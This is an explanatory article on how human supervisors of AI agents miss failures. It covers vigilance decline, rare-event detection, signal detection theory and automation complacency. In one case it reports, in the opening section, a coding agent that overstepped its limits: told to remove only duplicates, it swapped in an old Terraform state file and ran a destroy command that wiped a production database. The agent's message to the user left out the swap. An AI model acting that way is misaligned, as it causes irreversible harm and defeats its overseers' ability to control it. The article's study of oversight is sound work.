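# Perception and reporting biases of human supervisors monitoring AI systems

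## What does a supervisor of an AI system do, and where can error enter?

A person supervising an automated system watches it work and intervenes when it goes wrong. Pilots supervise autopilots, plant operators supervise process controllers, and radiologists supervise software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. More recently, software developers have begun to supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a file system or a web browser. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes supervision as a loop in which the supervisor monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, and intervenes if necessary. People make mistakes at every step of this loop, and also afterwards, when they describe what the system did and how closely they were watching it.

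### A deleted database

In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to new servers. He described the incident, which Fortune (2026) also covered, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform started to build everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, realised that it made no sense, and stopped the agent. Terraform had already created some duplicates, so he told the agent to delete those and leave the rest alone.

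The damage happened during this cleanup and can be described in five steps, starting with what the system did. Grigorev had fetched an archive from his old computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live infrastructure of a course platform holding two and a half years of student work. It then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes whatever the state file lists.

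The display showed a message that the agent could not finish the deletion by its current method and would use `terraform destroy` instead, which would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. The message was sensible as a remark about the duplicates.

Grigorev noticed the message but missed the unpacking of the archive. He concluded that the agent was still deleting only duplicates, so he let the command run. Then he found the course platform offline and the database gone, along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored the data about a day later.

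Last, he reported the incident in a public post, where he called it his own fault and wrote that he had relied too heavily on the agent.

### Errors of perception and errors of reporting

Perception here covers everything from the display to the supervisor's conclusion. According to Gaube and colleagues, for perception to succeed, the relevant information must be available, and the supervisor must detect it and interpret it correctly. Grigorev's case shows why these conditions should be considered separately. He writes that he didn't notice the unpacking, but he doesn't describe what was on the screen while it happened. A more attentive supervisor could have caught a line about the archive if one scrolled past, but if nothing appeared, only a better display would have helped.

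Reporting begins once the supervisor believes something. Suppose a colleague had asked Grigorev, a minute after the command finished, what the agent had just deleted. He would have said the duplicates, which would have been false but an accurate report of his belief. His error was one of perception. An error of reporting, strictly speaking, is a gap between what someone saw, did or believed and what they later say about it. The gap can be honest, for instance when their memory has changed or when a question requires a definite answer and they have only a vague impression. It can also be deliberate, as when a supervisor ticks a box marked "reviewed" knowing that they never opened the file.

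A researcher can't distinguish an honest misreport from a deliberate one by the answer alone. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle an agent's requests for permission, and 47.7% answered that they read them carefully. Some presumably do, others may sincerely overrate themselves, and a few may prefer the respectable answer. To tell these groups apart, a researcher needs a record of behaviour to compare with the answers.

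Sometimes a self-report (a person's own account of what they saw, did, felt or believed) is barely the person's own. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers who use coding agents and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening. One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that an AI wrote it.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

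A supervisor can step in before an AI system acts, while it is working, or after it has finished, and the timing changes which errors are likely.

When each action needs approval, the agent displays a request for permission, called an approval prompt, and waits until the person agrees. This control is weaker than it looks because the person is judging a description of the action, which may leave out whatever makes the action dangerous. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action expecting one thing and then watched the agent do another. Even an accurate description may not be enough. The command `terraform destroy` is harmless or ruinous depending on which state file is in place, and Grigorev, who thought the command logical when he read about it, would probably have approved a prompt for it too.

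When supervision consists of watching and intervening, the agent carries on unless someone stops it. This is roughly what Grigorev was doing, and it is common. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping agents as they work. The weakness is that not intervening counts as approval, even though a supervisor who was looking at another window leaves the same trace as one who examined the action and found it acceptable.

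Reviewing afterwards gives the supervisor time and a finished result to inspect, but any harm has already happened. Wu and colleagues also point out that an agent can read a file of passwords or delete data without leaving any sign of it in the code it hands over. Only 20% of their respondents logged or audited agent actions. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. All of these figures are self-reports from people recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so they are a guide to what developers say they do rather than a measurement of the profession.

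*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the literature's usual labels for supervisors: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate. Reviewing one finished task does not fit neatly into this scheme, since "over the loop" review covers aggregate performance and the reviewer is looking at a single case.

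In practice, supervisors combine these methods, and some of their work comes before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. They found that the developers set limits in advance and planned jointly with the agent, as well as monitoring it and reviewing its output.

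The balance among supervision methods is shifting away from per-action approval. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts. On its individual and team plans, the company has made an automated check the default in place of per-action approval. Developers on those plans can still watch and review, but they will see fewer requests.

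### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Whatever the method, the person does the part of the job that the machine does not. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this part is so hard, writing about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them, but then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The two that remain are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

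Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plants traditionally tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even a log with no errors is therefore not evidence that the operator was paying attention.

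Taking over is also difficult, because skills fade when people don't use them. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice at the controls. They also lack knowledge of the current situation. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas an operator called in by an alarm has to act on very little information. Later researchers discuss this as situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. Because something unusual is happening in an emergency, the operator needs more skill than average at a time when they have less. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore require the greatest investment in training.

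If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, as it might with an AI system, it is also unclear how a person can check those decisions. Bainbridge thought the operator could only judge whether they seemed "acceptable" at some more general level, and she called the monitor's task impossible where human judgement was inadequate to begin with.

How much of this applies to coding agents is partly an open question. Bainbridge's argument draws on experiments with displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas a coding agent's display is usually a fast stream of text in which harmful actions are rare. The point about taking over seems to apply more easily, because an agent can delete a database before anyone can work out what is going on. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and she thought engineers should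 not build the process if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

### Signal detection theory

The percentage of correct decisions is a misleading measure of how well someone monitors an AI system. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful, a supervisor who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineering in the 1950s, avoids this by counting four outcomes separately. A *hit* is a harmful action that the supervisor flags. A *miss* is a harmful action that the supervisor lets through. A *false alarm* is a safe action that the supervisor flags, and a *correct rejection* is a safe action that the supervisor lets through. Now take a supervisor who flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of safe ones:

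| | Supervisor flags it | Supervisor lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **10 harmful actions** | 9 hits | 1 miss |
| **990 safe actions** | about 50 false alarms | about 940 correct rejections |

This person catches nine of the ten harmful actions but raises about 59 alarms, of which only 9, or about 15%, are right. Most of the alarms are false because there are so many more safe actions than harmful ones, and 5% of 990 is more than 90% of 10. The person decides correctly 95% of the time, less often than the supervisor who never looked.

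The theory explains such results with a simple model. Every action gives the supervisor some degree of suspicion. Harmful actions produce more of it on average, but the amounts vary, so some safe actions look worse than some harmful ones. The supervisor flags whatever exceeds a certain threshold. Two quantities then describe the supervisor. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well they can tell harmful actions from safe ones, whatever their readiness to raise an alarm. The criterion, c, is how much evidence they require before raising one. Let H be the hit rate (hits divided by all harmful actions) and F the false-alarm rate (false alarms divided by all safe actions). Then:

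d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. In the example, d′ is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.93. The criterion is about 0.18, slightly above the neutral point of zero, so this supervisor leans slightly towards letting actions through. A d′ of zero would mean the supervisor flags harmful and safe actions at the same rate, which is no better than guessing.

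Suppose the supervisor gets tired of false alarms and demands stronger evidence, until they flag only 1% of safe actions. Their d′ is still 2.93, so the model gives a hit rate of about 73%. False alarms drop from about 50 to about 10, and 42% of alarms are now right, but misses rise from 1 in 10 to nearly 3 in 10. The supervisor has moved the threshold without losing any ability. A different supervisor might also have a 73% hit rate while still flagging 5% of safe actions, which gives a lower d′ of about 2.24. The two supervisors probably need different remedies. A change in incentives may move a threshold, while poor sensitivity calls for better information or more skill.

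A hit rate alone doesn't show why supervisors miss dangerous actions. Anthropic reports that paid testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their approval prompts. The testers may have failed to recognise the danger, or they may have become too ready to approve commands. To tell which, we would also need to know how often they refused safe commands.

With agents, harmful actions are rare, so estimates of the hit rate and d′ are unreliable. In the example, one more miss would lower the hit rate from 90% to 80% and d′ from 2.93 to 2.49. The calculation also works only if someone can classify each action as harmful or safe on its own. In Grigorev's case, the harm came from the combination of unpacking an archive, which was harmless by itself, and deleting duplicates, which he had asked for.

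### Omission, commission, workload and calibration

Signal detection theory provides a way to count errors but doesn't explain their causes. One cause is automation bias, which is using a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing other evidence. It can lead to an *omission error*, a failure to act because the machine gave no warning, or a *commission error*, following a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. Grigorev's decision has elements of both. He had no warning that the agent had swapped the state file, and he accepted its reasoning about `terraform destroy`, although he had handed over the old archive himself and might have asked what the agent had done with it. It is debatable whether his knowledge of the archive was enough contrary evidence to make this a commission error, and the two types are often hard to tell apart in real incidents.

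*Workload* is the demand a task makes on a person relative to that person's capacity. An agent can lower workload in some ways while raising it in others. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents agreed but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding.

*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated supervisor is 90% sure of each of a hundred judgements, about ninety should be correct. Good calibration is easy to mistake for good monitoring. In the example above, a supervisor who never looks at the screen and says they are 99% sure that each action is safe is perfectly calibrated but will miss every harmful action.

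## Why do supervisors miss more as time passes and as failures become rare?

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display comes from research that began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. Psychologists have since established that people detect fewer signals the longer they watch (the *vigilance decrement*) and miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the *prevalence effect*). Both findings bear on anyone supervising an AI system.

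### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth recreated the operators' working conditions in a laboratory but replaced the radar screen with a simpler display. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a thin line like a clock hand moved in regular steps against a white background and occasionally made a double jump. The observer had to spot the double jumps for two hours. Detection fell by roughly 10 to 15% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the remaining 90 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces declining curves from three laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour.

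Mackworth also looked for ways to stop the decline. According to Klein and Feltmate, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on the observer's performance could reduce or remove it, but urging the observer to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call barely rests the eyes, so eye strain is an unlikely cause.

Performance doesn't always take half an hour to decline, though. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which observers watch pictures that change every 0.8 seconds and look for the one in ten that stays up slightly longer. Their performance drops within three minutes. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites research suggesting that the decline may not occur at all when professionals read real mammograms, perhaps because finding a cancer matters to them.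 Mackworth's curve is therefore not a reliable guide to how long AI supervisors can safely keep watch.

### Overload, underload and resource control

Psychologists disagree about why performance declines. Their main theories make different predictions about what should happen when the task becomes harder or when accuracy pays:

| Theory | What goes wrong | If the task is harder | If accuracy pays |
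|---|---|---|---|
| Overload (resource theory) | Watching uses up a limited store of attention | Steeper decline | No help, or even a faster decline |
| Underload (mindlessness theory) | Monotony leads to automatic responding and boredom | Less decline, if the difficulty relieves the monotony | Less decline |
| Resource control | The store stays the same, but the control that keeps it on the task weakens | No steeper decline from memory load alone, given time to answer | Less decline, if the reward is a reason to keep control |

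Resource-control theory, the newest of the three, tries to reconcile the other two. Thomson and colleagues hold that the mind wanders by default, so keeping attention on a clock hand or an agent's log requires continuous effort from executive control, the ability to hold on to a goal and resist distraction. As that control weakens, the person has as much attention as before, but more of it goes to other thoughts.

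Older experiments seemed to support the overload explanation. Observers' performance declined faster when they had to compare each stimulus with one held in memory than when everything they needed was on the screen. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, suspected that this was partly an effect of timing, because consulting memory takes longer and experimenters often count slow answers as wrong. They had 57 students watch 1,200 pairs of coloured letters over 40 minutes, 40 of them critical. One group looked for pairs that differed in letter or colour, which they could see directly. The other looked for a red "p" with a blue "d", a combination they had to remember. The researchers used a pre-test to adjust the display time to each person's ability. The memory group declined more steeply only when the researchers imposed a deadline on the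 answers. Memory load apparently slowed people without making them worse at recognising the critical pairs. Eye tracking also showed growing delays in both groups, which suggests a common cause. For someone supervising an agent, recognising a problem slowly may be no better than missing it, because a destructive command can finish in seconds.

The evidence on reward is more complicated. In a study that preceded *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016), Esterman, Grosso and colleagues found that paying people for accuracy improved their performance throughout the session, but performance still declined just as steeply. This seemed to support the overload explanation. But when people earn or lose small amounts continuously, the money still at stake shrinks as the session goes on, so their motivation may decline too.

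Esterman and colleagues designed a task in which the stakes stayed constant. Photographs faded into one another every 0.8 seconds, and participants had to press a key for cities but not for mountains, which made up one in ten photographs. Everyone started with $18. In one version, each wrong press cost 25 cents. In the other, participants could lose all $18 on a single mountain with a green outline, which they believed might appear at any moment, though it always came after ten minutes. In the group that did the small-loss version first, sensitivity (d′) declined by about 0.08 a minute in that version. Sensitivity declined less while the large loss was still ahead, mainly among people who had already practiced on the small-loss version. The main experiment had only 36 participants, so the dependence on order calls for some caution. Still, if performance declines because people use up a store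 of attention, it is hard to see why keeping $18 at stake would make that store last longer. Esterman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which performance declined over two hours and then recovered when the researchers offered a reward.

Both results fit the idea that people weigh watching against other things they could be thinking about, and gradually stop finding it worthwhile. They also fit resource control theory, which predicts that executive control should decline alongside detection. Two earlier tests had gone against the theory. One found no change in executive control over time, and the other found that tiring executive control beforehand did not affect vigilance. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues argued in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) that neither test had measured both declines together. They reanalysed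 data from 617 people who spent about 33 minutes on a mixed task. On some trials participants reported the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it, which measures executive control, and on others they had to notice that the arrow was out of line. The two abilities declined together, but the correlations across individuals were small, and the team's combined measure of change in executive control was unreliable. The reward experiments count against the simplest overload theory, but they do not establish resource control.

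### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion?

A fall in detections can come from lower sensitivity (d′), a stricter criterion or both. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the criterion becomes stricter, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who used a clock whose hand occasionally paused, concluded that d′ falls. Klein and Feltmate point out that detections had not declined in Broadbent and Gregory's experiment, so there was no decrement to explain.

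The disagreement continued for decades. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. The criterion rose with time, especially when large disks were rare, but d′ did not change. In the following decade John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed more than ten studies that found no fall in d′. He also described contrary studies, including five more by Mackworth or Taylor that used the same clock. Some researchers proposed that the criterion shifts when events come slowly and sensitivity falls when they come fast. If so, people watching an agent's fast-moving log would become less able to spot trouble over time.

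Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 to much of the evidence for lost sensitivity. A loss of sensitivity should lower hits and raise false alarms, while a stricter criterion should lower both. But in most vigilance tasks people raise hardly any false alarms from the start, and as Skinner and Giesbrecht explain, a rate that starts at zero cannot drop. The researcher then sees only a fall in hits, which either change could cause.

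When a researcher records no false alarms, the estimate of an observer's sensitivity (d′) can fall even though true sensitivity hasn't changed. Suppose an observer flags 90% of signals and 0.1% of harmless events, which is a true d′ of 4.37. In a block with 200 harmless events, the researcher will usually record no false alarms. Since the formula cannot handle a rate of zero, the researcher substitutes half an event in 200, or 0.25%, and gets a d′ of 4.09. Later the observer becomes stricter and flags only 70% of signals, with no change in true sensitivity. The real false-alarm rate is now below one in ten thousand, but the researcher again records zero and substitutes 0.25%, which gives a d′ of 3.33, about 0.76 lower than the first estimate.

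A third possibility is that the observer sometimes isn't watching. If the supervisor from the earlier example, who flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of safe ones, spends a third of the session looking at another window, they flag 60% of the harmful actions and 3.3% of the safe ones over the whole session. Their d′ appears to fall from 2.93 to 2.09 and their criterion to rise from 0.18 to 0.79, even though their judgment is unchanged when they are watching.

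More recent studies try to separate these lapses from the other two changes by varying the strength of the signal. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one such study found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses, but later studies confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. However, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) includes an experiment with an 18-minute task in which sensitivity fell substantially and the criterion became stricter. Lower sensitivity therefore has the weakest support of the three changes, but it is too early to rule it out.

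### When failures are rare

Supervisors miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, even at the start of a shift. The standard demonstration is a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, whose figures Kunar and colleagues restate. Searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained a target, and 30% when 1% did.

Many real searches involve targets rarer than that. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) puts the rate of breast cancer in North American screening at three or four cases per 1,000 women. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of one gun per 116,394 screenings of airport luggage. The introduction to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists evidence of the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers,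 as well as in students in laboratories.

In these searches, unlike in the clock test, the image stays on the screen until the searcher moves on. An approval prompt works the same way, while watching an agent's log scroll past is closer to the clock test. Stopping a search too early can therefore explain the effect only in tasks where the person decides when to stop.

### Stricter judgement, early stopping and mind wandering

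The best-documented explanation is that people adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they need more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a task with targets in 40 to 60% of displays and one with targets in 1 to 30%. When targets were rarer, the criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. Professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices.

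The true shift may be smaller. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because weak results went unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. In most of the low-prevalence tasks, targets appeared in 2 to 5% of displays. Few tasks had targets in fewer than 1% of displays, which is probably the rate a supervisor of a reasonably safe agent would face.

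A stricter criterion explains misses in which people look at a target and reject it, but in many misses they never look at the target. Wolfe and Van Wert therefore proposed that when targets are rare, people both require more evidence before calling something a target and stop searching sooner. In an eye-tracking study that Becker and colleagues cite, targets appeared in 10% of displays, and searchers had never looked at the target in 76% of misses.

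The prevalence effect persists even when people can't stop searching early, which suggests that stopping early isn't its main cause. Becker and colleagues had participants watch letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes and press a key when they saw a target. Participants never had to declare that there wasn't one. The effect was about as large as with still displays. In a second experiment, people looked for both "T" and "L" at the same time, with one letter four times as common as the other. They missed the rare one more often, although giving up early should have affected both letters equally. Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity raises an "activation threshold", which is roughly how much an item must resemble the target before it attracts attention. Whether or not that is right, the prevalence effect probably still affects someone watching a continuous stream of agent actions,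 even though there is no search to cut short.

A more recent proposal is that rarity makes people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays online for a "T" among "L" shapes. For 27 people, 10% of displays contained a "T"; for the other 33, 50% did. Following 25% of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when they said their minds had wandered. On displays with a target, the group with rare targets also reported more mind wandering. Adding prevalence to a statistical model that already included mind wandering did little to improve its predictions of who would miss a target.

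Dewis and colleagues think that rarity encourages mind wandering and also has a direct effect. They don't conclude that mind wandering explains everything. The competing models were often close, and that conclusion would be hard to reconcile with two decades of research.

The study may also overstate how many misses mind wandering causes. Nobody knows before a display appears whether it will contain a target, so people's minds should wander equally often on both kinds of display. Yet the group with rare targets clearly reported more wandering only when a target was present. Without a target, the difference between the groups was too small to be sure of. This could be chance, since each person in that group answered the question after only about 35 displays with a target. Alternatively, finding a target may bring people back to the task or convince them that they had been concentrating all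 along. Some of the reported wandering would then be a result of missing the target. The researchers withheld feedback so that people wouldn't infer their state of mind from their mistakes, but people who find a "T" know they have found it without feedback.

### Feedback and learned expectations

If the criterion depends on how common people believe targets are, changing that belief should change the criterion. Feedback is one way to change it. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right increased the criterion shift by nearly one standard deviation. They suggest that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn more quickly to expect none. Summaries at the end of a block had no reliable effect, but all six estimates for summaries came from a single publication.

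In some tasks, such as spotting road hazards or checking whether two photographs show the same face, people show the prevalence effect only if they get feedback. When people sort items one at a time along a continuous scale without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect, and they begin to include borderline cases they would previously have excluded. In visual search, the effect seems to persist without feedback. Becker and colleagues and Dewis and colleagues gave none, and both found that people missed more of the rare targets.

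Caruso and colleagues infer that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect compared with workplaces where people rarely learn whether they were right. It is unclear which setting an AI supervisor's work resembles. Supervisors rarely hear afterwards that an approval was correct, but they may take the absence of visible problems as confirmation, even when the agent has introduced an error that no test reveals.

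Kunar and colleagues showed that even false feedback can shift the criterion. They asked untrained volunteers to look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%, regardless of their actual performance. These volunteers missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a group without feedback. Their criterion had loosened, but their d′ had not detectably changed. Volunteers told that they were doing better than average performed like those given no feedback. In a second experiment, false feedback about both misses and false alarms increased false alarms without reducing misses.

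Telling people the true rate does not fully correct the expectations they formed from experience. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, had 48 students act as firefighters in a virtual burning building, where they had to remove explosive cylinders from among harmless ones of similar width. During training, each mission had an average of either two or six explosive cylinders out of 25. Before the test, the researchers truthfully told everyone whether the number would rise, fall or stay about the same. Students whose hazards became rarer still removed more harmless cylinders than students whose hazards stayed at a similar level, because they acted partly on what they had learned in training.

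Supervisors usually have the reverse problem. After hundreds of harmless actions, they may learn that something has changed, such as the agent gaining access to a live database, and still judge the agent by its earlier record. Tai and colleagues' experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because the students missed few hazards in any condition. They also describe a more relevant earlier experiment, in which people who had first searched for rare targets spent longer looking once they were told to expect many, but continued to miss more.

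### The best criterion for a rare failure

So far it may sound as though a stricter criterion is always a mistake. In fact, signal detection theory implies that an ideal observer should also become stricter when targets are rare. To minimise total cost, the observer should flag an action when the evidence for harm is strong enough to outweigh both the rarity of harmful actions and the cost of a false alarm. The evidence is measured by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this degree of suspicion would be if the action were harmful than if it were safe. The observer should flag the action when the ratio exceeds β:

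β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Here p is the proportion of actions that are harmful, and correct decisions carry no penalty. Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, the corresponding criterion is c = ln(β) / d′, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Take a supervisor with a d′ of 2 and an agent whose actions are harmful 1% of the time. If misses and false alarms cost the same, β is 99 and the best criterion is 4.60 / 2, or about 2.30, which is very strict. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the two factors cancel, β is 1 and the best criterion is zero. Over 10,000 actions, the same supervisor would get these results:

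| | Misses and false alarms cost the same | A miss costs 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Best criterion, c | 2.30 | 0 |
| Harmful actions caught, out of 100 | about 10 | about 84 |
| Harmful actions missed | about 90 | about 16 |
| Safe actions flagged, out of 9,900 | about 5 | about 1,571 |
| Total errors | about 95 | about 1,587 |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the supervisor who misses 90% of the harmful actions is using the best criterion, since no other would produce fewer errors. Even so, approving everything unseen would produce 100 errors, only about five more. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the strict criterion is much worse than the neutral one. Its errors are then as bad as about 8,900 false alarms, compared with about 3,100 for the neutral criterion.

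A high miss rate can therefore be a sign that the supervisor is giving misses too little weight. A supervisor told only to be accurate has in effect been told that every error is equally bad. In practice the balance may be even worse, because a false alarm causes the supervisor immediate delay and perhaps complaints from colleagues, whereas the harm from a miss may come much later or fall on someone else. Kunar and colleagues cite work by Navalpakkam and colleagues in which changing the incentives, by paying people for correct answers and penalising them for misses, reduced the prevalence effect.

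The searchers in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment seem to have done rather well by this standard. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one. If their false-alarm rate was also 7%, their d′ was about 2.95. An observer with that sensitivity who wanted only to minimise errors would miss about 53% of targets at 1% prevalence, whereas the searchers missed 30%. The comparison is rough, because the false-alarm rate is an assumption and the model leaves out early stopping, but it gives little reason to call the searchers lazy.

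Poor eyesight is not a promising explanation either. The experiments in *Errors in visual search* (2024) suggest that when targets are clearly visible, misses may be almost entirely random, so a person who overlooks a target might well find it on another try.

Some supervisors may have a low hit rate because they can barely tell harmful actions from safe ones (a d′ close to zero), and changing the consequences of misses and false alarms won't help them. A looser criterion does help the supervisor in the table, but it produces nearly 19 false alarms for every harmful action caught. If better information raised d′ from 2 to 3, that supervisor could catch the same 84% of harmful actions while flagging about 225 safe actions instead of 1,571.

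## Why do supervisors check a reliable system less, and how does workload matter?

The observers in Mackworth's clock test had nothing to do except watch. Most people who supervise machines also have other work, and they may watch a machine less once they think they can leave it alone. Aviation safety specialists call this complacency, and NASA's database of flight incidents had a category for it in the 1970s. NASA defined it as a state of mind, a self-satisfied assumption that all is well. Researchers now mostly use the word for an observable behavior, checking an automated system less than its actual risk of failure warrants.

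### The flight-simulation experiments

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three jobs at once on a computer screen. With a joystick, they kept a drifting target in the middle of a window. They also pumped fuel between tanks to keep the two main tanks at a set level. The third job was to watch four gauges for pointers that moved out of range, and a computer handled most of this job. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. If the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer repaired it within four seconds. If it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

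For one group, the computer's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half the group, and 9 for the other half. For a second group, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected constant reliability to cause more complacency, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

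Both groups had been equally good at spotting faults when they did the whole job by hand. Once the computer was helping, the group with changing reliability was soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed, while the group with constant reliability continued to catch few of them. For the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the researchers switched off the computer's help. The constant-reliability group improved but still detected fewer faults than the other group.

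*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal article that followed, added a second experiment, bringing the total to 40 people. When the gauges were the only task, people caught the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So in this simulation, people became complacent only when the automation was predictable and they had something else to do.

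The experiments give less support to the idea that people check a system less because it is reliable. In a 1992 study, people whose computer missed seven faults in each block were about as bad at catching them as people whose computer missed two. This surprised the researchers, but it could be due to chance, since the comparison split an already small group in half. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites several studies that found more complacency with more reliable systems. In one of them, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

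The 1992 report also gives no false-alarm rates, so we can't tell whether the results reflect lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion, or participants looking at the fuel tanks instead.

Most real systems fail far less often than even the better computer, which missed a fault every five minutes. So in 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a session. People were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. This resembles the vigilance decrement, except that these people had almost nothing to detect. It is hard to learn much from this kind of experiment, because each session yields only one hit or miss.

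### How attention moves to other tasks

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency as a result of how people divide their attention among several tasks. Manual tasks go wrong quickly and visibly when neglected, while the automated task usually runs well on its own, so people shift their attention towards the manual ones. Each uneventful period makes this seem safe, and they check the automation even less.

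The 1992 simulation would have encouraged this. If a participant missed a fault, the pointer returned to normal after ten seconds without any message about the fault. Someone busy with the fuel pumps could have missed five faults in ten minutes and thought nothing had gone wrong. This may be one reason people with the worse computer were no more watchful than the others, although the researchers did not test it.

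Another experiment in the same 1992 report supports the idea that the tasks competed. When a computer took over the joystick or the fuel pumps, people spotted faults faster on the gauges, which they were now checking by hand. The benefit faded with practice, presumably because people could then manage all three tasks without help.

Even a small competing task can draw attention away from an automated system. In 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011 crashed in clear weather while its crew were preoccupied with a cockpit indicator light and had not noticed that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) uses the crash as an example of how people lose track of what an automated system is doing. A developer who starts a coding agent and then answers messages in another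 window has divided attention in a similar way, and will hear complaints only about neglected messages.

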